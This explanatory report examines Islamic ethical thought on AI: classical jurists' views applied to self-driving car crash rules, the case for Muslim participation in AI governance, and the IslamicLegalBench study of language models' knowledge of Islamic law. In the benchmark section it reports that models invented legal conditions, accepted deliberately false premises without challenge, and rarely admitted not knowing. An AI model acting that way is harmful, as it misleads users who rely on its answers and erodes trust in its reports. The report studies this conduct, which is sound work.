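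He places al-Juwayni, who died in 1085, and his student al-Ghazali on the side of duty. Both held that people learn what is good from revelation, not by calculating pleasure and pain. The sinking boat example Ahmad cited does show that jurists took such dilemmas seriously. But as Elmahjub (2022) describes in *Normative account of Islamic bioethics in end-of-life care*, al-Ghazali forbade the passengers to throw one person overboard to save the majority, because that one life is sacred.

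Al-Ghazali seems to have reasoned differently about an invading army that uses Muslim captives as a human shield. He allowed the defenders to strike, even though the captives would die. Some scholars therefore call him a utilitarian. Elmahjub disagrees because al-Ghazali required that the entire community's survival be at stake, not just a majority's, and admitted that his conclusion was open to judgment. No car crash threatens an entire community, so a programmer could not use this exception.

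Elmahjub places Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210) and Ibn Abd al-Salam (d. 1261) on the side of consequences. Al-Razi defined benefit as pleasure and harm as pain, and judged acts by the balance between them. Ibn Abd al-Salam added that goods and harms come in degrees, so an act can be anything from obligatory to forbidden depending on how much of each it brings. Al-Shatibi agreed with al-Ghazali that revelation determines what is good, but told jurists to consider an act's results and accepted sacrificing one life to save many.

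Programmers who followed these positions would write different software. Under al-Ghazali's rule, the car with failed brakes should not swerve into the person on the pavement, even to save five others. It also should not drive its passenger into a wall to save pedestrians, a case even closer to throwing someone off the boat. Al-Shatibi's rule would favour swerving in the first case and probably hitting the wall in the second. A programmer who followed Ibn Abd al-Salam would have to compare injuries as well as deaths, and might let the car risk breaking one person's leg to avoid killing another.

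The boat is an imperfect model for software because its passengers would know whom they were killing, whereas a programmer writes the rule long before any crash, when anyone might turn out to be the one or among the five. If minimising deaths lowered everybody's risk, a follower of al-Ghazali could argue that the rule sacrifices nobody in particular. Another follower could answer that, in a crash, the car still steers into a particular person.

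Contemporary Muslim scholars also leave room for both positions. Sedick answers a question about the trolley problem in *May One Commit Lesser Harm to Prevent Greater Harm?* by citing a maxim that one repels a greater harm by committing a lesser one. Ibn Abd al-Salam reported a consensus on this principle. But al Haj says in *Weighing Between Evils and Goods* (2025) that some acts, such as murder, remain forbidden even under duress. Jurists can accept both statements and still disagree about whether steering into a bystander is a lesser harm or a murder.

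Western writers on crash rules divide along the same lines, and some want a compromise. Kasap (2025), in *Philosophical grounds for regulating the lawful operation of autonomous vehicles*, proposes compulsory settings that minimise overall damage without discriminating by sex, wealth, age or race. The ban on discrimination by wealth matters because, as *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* warns, manufacturers could make cars drive differently depending on how wealthy a district is, to reduce liability claims. Either Islamic position would give a regulator grounds to forbid this, since neither treats a person's life as worth more because they are rich.

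Muslim and Western writers differ more in their reasons than in their conclusions. Elmahjub explains that in Islamic theology God owns human life and people hold it in trust, so personal autonomy carries much less weight than in Western medical ethics. A regulator who reasoned this way would be reluctant to let buyers choose whose life their car protects. Kasap also wants these settings to be compulsory, but doesn't rely on the theology.

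For end-of-life care, Elmahjub prefers a middle course where the duty to preserve life comes first but the right choice can also depend on who is choosing. He would not blame a father for saving his own son instead of a larger number of strangers. That allowance would be of little use to a programmer, who has no special relationship with anyone in the crash. A sincere evaluator earns a reward from God whatever he decides, so two programmers could choose opposite rules and both be rewarded, but a regulator would still have to pick one.

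### Whether Qadir changed his mind

Any explanation of why Qadir answered the crash question is an inference. Elmahjub and Qadir expect self-driving cars to spread to many cultures, and they object that Western ethics dominates the debate about how the cars should behave. The likeliest explanation is that Qadir wanted a say in how the cars work once others have built them, even if he doubted that anyone should build them. That would not require him to have changed his mind about the crash question. The decision to answer it may also have been more Elmahjub's than his.

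There is better evidence that Qadir's presentation of Islamic ethics changed. In 2022 he and his co-authors offered a single framework meant to avoid the problems of both consequentialism and deontology. A year later, he and Elmahjub found versions of both within the Islamic tradition. His later work also gives more room to disagreement. *IslamicLegalBench* covers several schools of Islamic law. In *WorldView-Bench* (2025), Qadir and colleagues tried to make language models less Western by having several AI agents, each representing a different culture, write answers together. In 2022 he and his co-authors had warned that a community's preferences may not be right, and had doubted that better technology would solve ethical problems. The 2025 method is a technical way to include more points of view, and it does not determine which of them is right.

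A change of co-author could explain this just as well as a change of mind could. In 2023 Raquib published *Commentary on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, a critique of an article by Elmahjub, who replied in *Navigating the Intersections of AI and Islamic Ethics*. By his account, she challenged his interpretation of maslaha, his application of Islamic jurisprudence to AI, and his treatment of standard Islamic values. Qadir's two main collaborators on Islamic ethics therefore disagree about maslaha, one of its central concepts, and his joint papers seem to follow the view of whichever one he is writing with.

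## Why he wants Muslims to take part in governing AI

Raquib and Elmahjub disagree about maslaha, but each has joined Qadir in arguing that Islamic thought deserves a larger place in decisions about AI. None of them sets the argument out formally. The case that Qadir and Raquib make in their Daily Pakistan interview and in the 2022 paper comes to roughly this:

1. AI carries the values of the people who make it.
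2. The world's roughly two billion Muslims have little say in making it.
3. People accept rules rooted in their own tradition more readily than rules that seem foreign.
4. Muslims should therefore help write the rules for AI.

### The evidence for the premises

The claim with the most evidence is that AI carries its makers' values. Raquib, Qadir and their colleagues cite research showing that commercial face-analysis services made the most errors on women from minorities. They also mention that Google once completed the search "Women should" with "stay at home". They conclude that models reflect the data they learn from and the views of whoever builds them.

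But a model's builders and its training data are separate causes of bias. Google's engineers probably did not think women should stay at home, and a Muslim engineer who trained the same model on the same data would have got much the same result. These cases show that AI is not neutral, but they don't show that different builders would fix the bias.

*JaleesBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants as spiritual companions, cites a study that put 150 everyday ethical questions from real chats, on subjects such as grief and honesty, to 27 language models. The models brought up religion less often than people in a survey expected. The gap was wider for practical, personal problems, where people rely on religion most. A widow asking how to cope might get advice about sleep and counselling but nothing about prayer. The study covers religion in general, though, so it does not show that models leave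 out Islam more than other faiths.

The evidence that Muslims have little say in AI is weaker. The 2022 paper gives the number of Muslims in the world, but not how many work at AI companies or helped write the ethics guidelines it criticises. It does report that companies test unfinished products in low- and middle-income countries, where data laws are weak, but that complaint is more about poverty than religion. The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first AI minister in 2017, and an official there has far more influence over AI than a farmer in Punjab, though both may be Muslim.

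Muslim voices are also more common in research than when Qadir and Raquib complained that they were scarce. *A Thousand Minarets, A Million Parameters*, a survey of journal publications on AI and Islamic concepts, counted 36 in 2020 and 159 in 2025. But publishing an article doesn't give anyone control over what a company builds. The Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation, argues that Muslims should get involved in AI early, citing the history of social media. It says companies developed those platforms without much Muslim involvement, and their algorithms went on to shape narratives about Islam and restrict Muslims' content.

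The 2022 paper cites no data for the claim about acceptance. Qadir acknowledged this to Daily Pakistan, calling the claim "our belief". The belief is reasonable because a government that sees international AI rules as a new form of colonialism may refuse to enforce them. Researchers could test it by showing Pakistani developers the same privacy rule, justifying it to half of them by amanah and to the other half by European law, and seeing which half complied more.

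Muslim governments have also done little to test Islamic ethics as a framework for AI. Dubai's 2019 guidelines on AI ethics addressed a global audience and drew very little on Islam. Qatar's national strategy of the same year called for AI ethics rooted in the local context but gave almost no detail. Saudi Arabia's 2022 principles affirmed the country's cultural values but barely explained how those values should affect an AI system.

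### How well language models know Islamic law

Qadir has since helped produce better evidence about representation. *WorldView-Bench*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, argues that the training of language models reinforces Western ways of thinking. *IslamicLegalBench*, which he, Elmahjub and four colleagues released in February 2026, tests how much models know about Islamic law when they cannot look anything up.

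A law professor, presumably Elmahjub, read 38 legal texts from the eighth century to modern times and drew 271 questions and answers from them. The team turned these into 718 test items. The texts represent seven schools, or traditions of legal interpretation: the four main Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), the Twelver and Zaydi schools of Shiite Islam, and the small Zahiri school. The four main Sunni schools supplied 29 of the 38 texts, partly because more of their works have been digitized.

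The items cover 13 kinds of task. About seven in ten test knowledge of simple facts, such as who wrote a book or whether it discusses a certain concept. Others require a model to list the exact conditions for a valid contract. The most advanced require it to explain the reason for a ruling, compare schools, or apply a rule to a new case, such as selling a car that the seller only plans to buy next week.

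The team tested nine models available between mid and late 2025. OpenAI's o3 marked the answers, and two experts in Islamic law independently graded a sample of 140, with fairly close agreement. These are the results when the models saw worked examples first:

| Model | Correct | Hallucination | False premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 21% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 19% | 8% |
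| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 28% | 8% |
| Grok-4 | 62% | 28% | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54% | 34% | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | 49% | 38% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47% | 32% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33% | 59% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 57% | 73% |

The team counts both wrong answers and partly correct answers with invented details as hallucinations. The last column comes from 51 questions that contain a deliberate mistake, such as calling a well-known Hanafi work Maliki. A model was counted as accepting the false premise if it answered without challenging the mistake. According to the abstract, six models did this more than 40% of the time, but the detailed results show five.

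Small differences in the overall scores mean little. Each score is a plain average across the 13 tasks, and the task of comparing schools has only five questions, so one answer there moves a model's total by about 1.5 points.

The models did particularly badly on questions that required a text's exact content. For example, when the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Abu Hanifa's conditions for a salam contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later, it invented two of them. Yet it correctly explained, from the same book, why jurists forbid selling one debt for another. A trader who had checked that explanation would have little reason to doubt the invented conditions. The models also rarely answered that they didn't know, and none declined more than 4% of the questions overall.

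Elmahjub, Qadir and their colleagues infer that the models' training data contained too little Islamic law. The results fit this, especially since worked examples barely helped, but the team could not inspect the data. They also asked every question in English and deliberately favoured texts that are less common online. They left out books devoted only to ritual, so the test hardly measures how well the models handle prayer and fasting, which may be what Muslims ask about most. The much stronger models released since then may do better.

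FiqhQA, an earlier test that the team describes, does cover worship, but only in the four main Sunni schools. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 46% of the questions right in English but only 28% in Arabic. It also did better on Hanafi law (56%) than on Maliki law (37%). A Moroccan who follows the Maliki school and asks in Arabic may get worse answers than a British Hanafi who asks in English.

None of this settles who should govern AI. As their main remedy, Elmahjub, Qadir and their colleagues propose training models on far more Islamic legal texts, which would improve the answers but is mostly a job for engineers. A company could train a model on every surviving work of Islamic law, and the model could answer all 718 questions correctly, without any Muslim outside the company gaining influence over what the company built next. *JaleesBench* also places the test among those that measure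 what a model knows or professes, rather than the moral character it shows in use.

### The Lahore conference

Participants in the First International Conference on Islamic Ethics and Artificial Intelligence, held in Lahore in 2021, said more about power. They included Islamic scholars, Muslim AI professionals, ethicists, and experts in policy and design, some of them online. After two days of discussion they agreed on 12 points, which the 2022 paper lists. The paper does not give the number of participants or indicate whether anyone dissented, so the list is best read as the organisers' summary.

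Three of the points are that AI can do great good and great harm, that it amplifies whatever people use it for, and that technology alone will not solve the problems it causes, because people's habits and outlook have to change too.

Five points concern how to judge AI. Benefits and harms include more than material ones. Ethics, policy and law must protect dignity as well as the five classical objectives of Islamic law. Preventing harm takes priority, and AI must not be used to aid zulm (injustice). Researchers should study the effects on individuals, communities and the environment together, with a universal outlook that other religious and ethical traditions could share.

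The remaining four are about who should be in charge. The participants agreed that nobody should approach AI from the narrow self-interest of one person, corporation or country. They observed that large technology companies, some with more users than large countries have people, run their services according to their own commercial interests. They therefore called for national and international institutions and agreements to ensure that technology benefits everyone.

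The international part matters because one country often has little leverage. If Pakistan objected to how a foreign platform ranked the news, it could fine the company, which might ignore the fine, or block the service, which would hurt its own citizens. A group of countries acting together would be harder for a company to ignore. Pakistani users also live with many of the effects of Section 230, a 1996 American law they had no vote on, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. AbuTaleb and colleagues criticise the law as an example of putting growth before responsibility.

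The participants also agreed that principles are not enough without moral, educational, economic and legal systems to support them. Suppose a lending app's model learns to target people who repay late, because their fees make them the most profitable customers. A principle of fairness will not stop this while the company earns more by ignoring the principle. A law could cap the fees, which would also remove much of the incentive. Education could help the app's engineers recognise what the model had learned to do, and moral training might give one of them the courage to object. This is one of the most useful points on the list, and non-Muslims can accept it too.

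### One voice or a system for everyone

In the last and much more ambitious of the 12 points, the participants say that the world needs a system that thinks for all humanity and that Islam can provide it. An Arab News opinion piece, *What Islam can contribute to the global AI ethics debate*, similarly credits the Arab-Islamic world with "precisely the ethical architecture needed" to guide AI. Qadir and his co-authors make a more modest claim in the conclusion of the 2022 paper, saying that engaging with their framework would enrich the global discussion of AI ethics and provide a basis for dialogue.

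The modest claim is easy to accept, because Muslim jurists have argued for centuries about uncertain harms and conflicting duties, and an atheist could learn from those arguments.

The ambitious claim conflicts with Qadir's own point about acceptance. If Pakistanis resist rules that seem foreign, Brazilian Catholics and secular Swedes will presumably resist Islamic ones. Qadir and his co-authors could reply that AI's ethical problems are global, so no single culture's outlook can be the basis for solving them, and that revelation is not just a cultural outlook. But this will persuade only people who already accept the revelation. They could also reply that almost everyone wants to protect life and prevent oppression. But then people in each country would accept the rules for their own reasons, which supports only the modest claim that Islam is one source of support among several.

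Elmahjub comes closer to the modest claim in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*. He thinks the debate about AI ethics has been mainly Western, and argues for "pluralist" benchmarking, which would draw on more than one ethical tradition to set standards for AI. Islam would contribute more than one answer, since he accepts two readings of maslaha. If asked whether hospitals should share patients' records to train a diagnostic model, one Muslim adviser might stress the lives it could save, and another the duty to keep the records confidential.

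One difficulty with pluralism is that a tradition's values may be harsh on some of the people who live under them. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) discusses whether a model should reproduce values that penalise a minority, such as LGBTQ+ people in Islamic autocracies. It proposes a common minimum standard, comparable to the Geneva Convention, and gives the OECD's AI principles as an example. Qadir and his 2022 co-authors should have some sympathy with this, because they warned that a community's preferences are not always just. But Muslims could reasonably ask to help write that standard too.

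### Who would speak for Muslims

Researchers have handled the diversity of Islamic scholarship differently when building tests for AI. *IslamTrust* measures models against ethical principles shared by the Sunni schools. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) favours no school but covers only the Sunni tradition. *IslamicLegalBench* includes Shiite law and allows for different valid rulings from different schools. Relying on consensus makes it easier to give a regulator a clear answer, but in this case it leaves out Shiites. Including more schools is fairer, but the regulator may have to choose between them.

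Sunni and Shiite authorities do agree that AI should not replace human religious scholars, so Muslims could present a common position on that question. *IslamicLegalBench* reports that Nahdlatul Ulama, an Indonesian Muslim organisation, prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas (religious rulings), and that clerical leaders in Iran say robots cannot replace senior clerics. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to vet whatever AI produces on religious matters. But scholars have their own authority to protect on this question, and agreement may be harder to find on facial recognition or self-driving cars.

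The National's *The Muslim world should develop halal AI ecosystems* (2025), an opinion piece, recommends creating an AI Fatwa Council that would work in parallel with the OECD and UNESCO, certify products as ethical and train scholars to understand AI. The council would give regulators someone to consult. But whoever appointed its members would decide which schools of thought were represented, and a government that funded it might object to a fatwa against its use of surveillance cameras.

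In September 2024, Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority and ICESCO, an intergovernmental organisation for education, science and culture in the Islamic world, launched the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World. The charter is closer to the international agreements that the Lahore participants wanted than any academic paper could be. However, ICESCO's member states do not include India, which has about 200 million Muslims.
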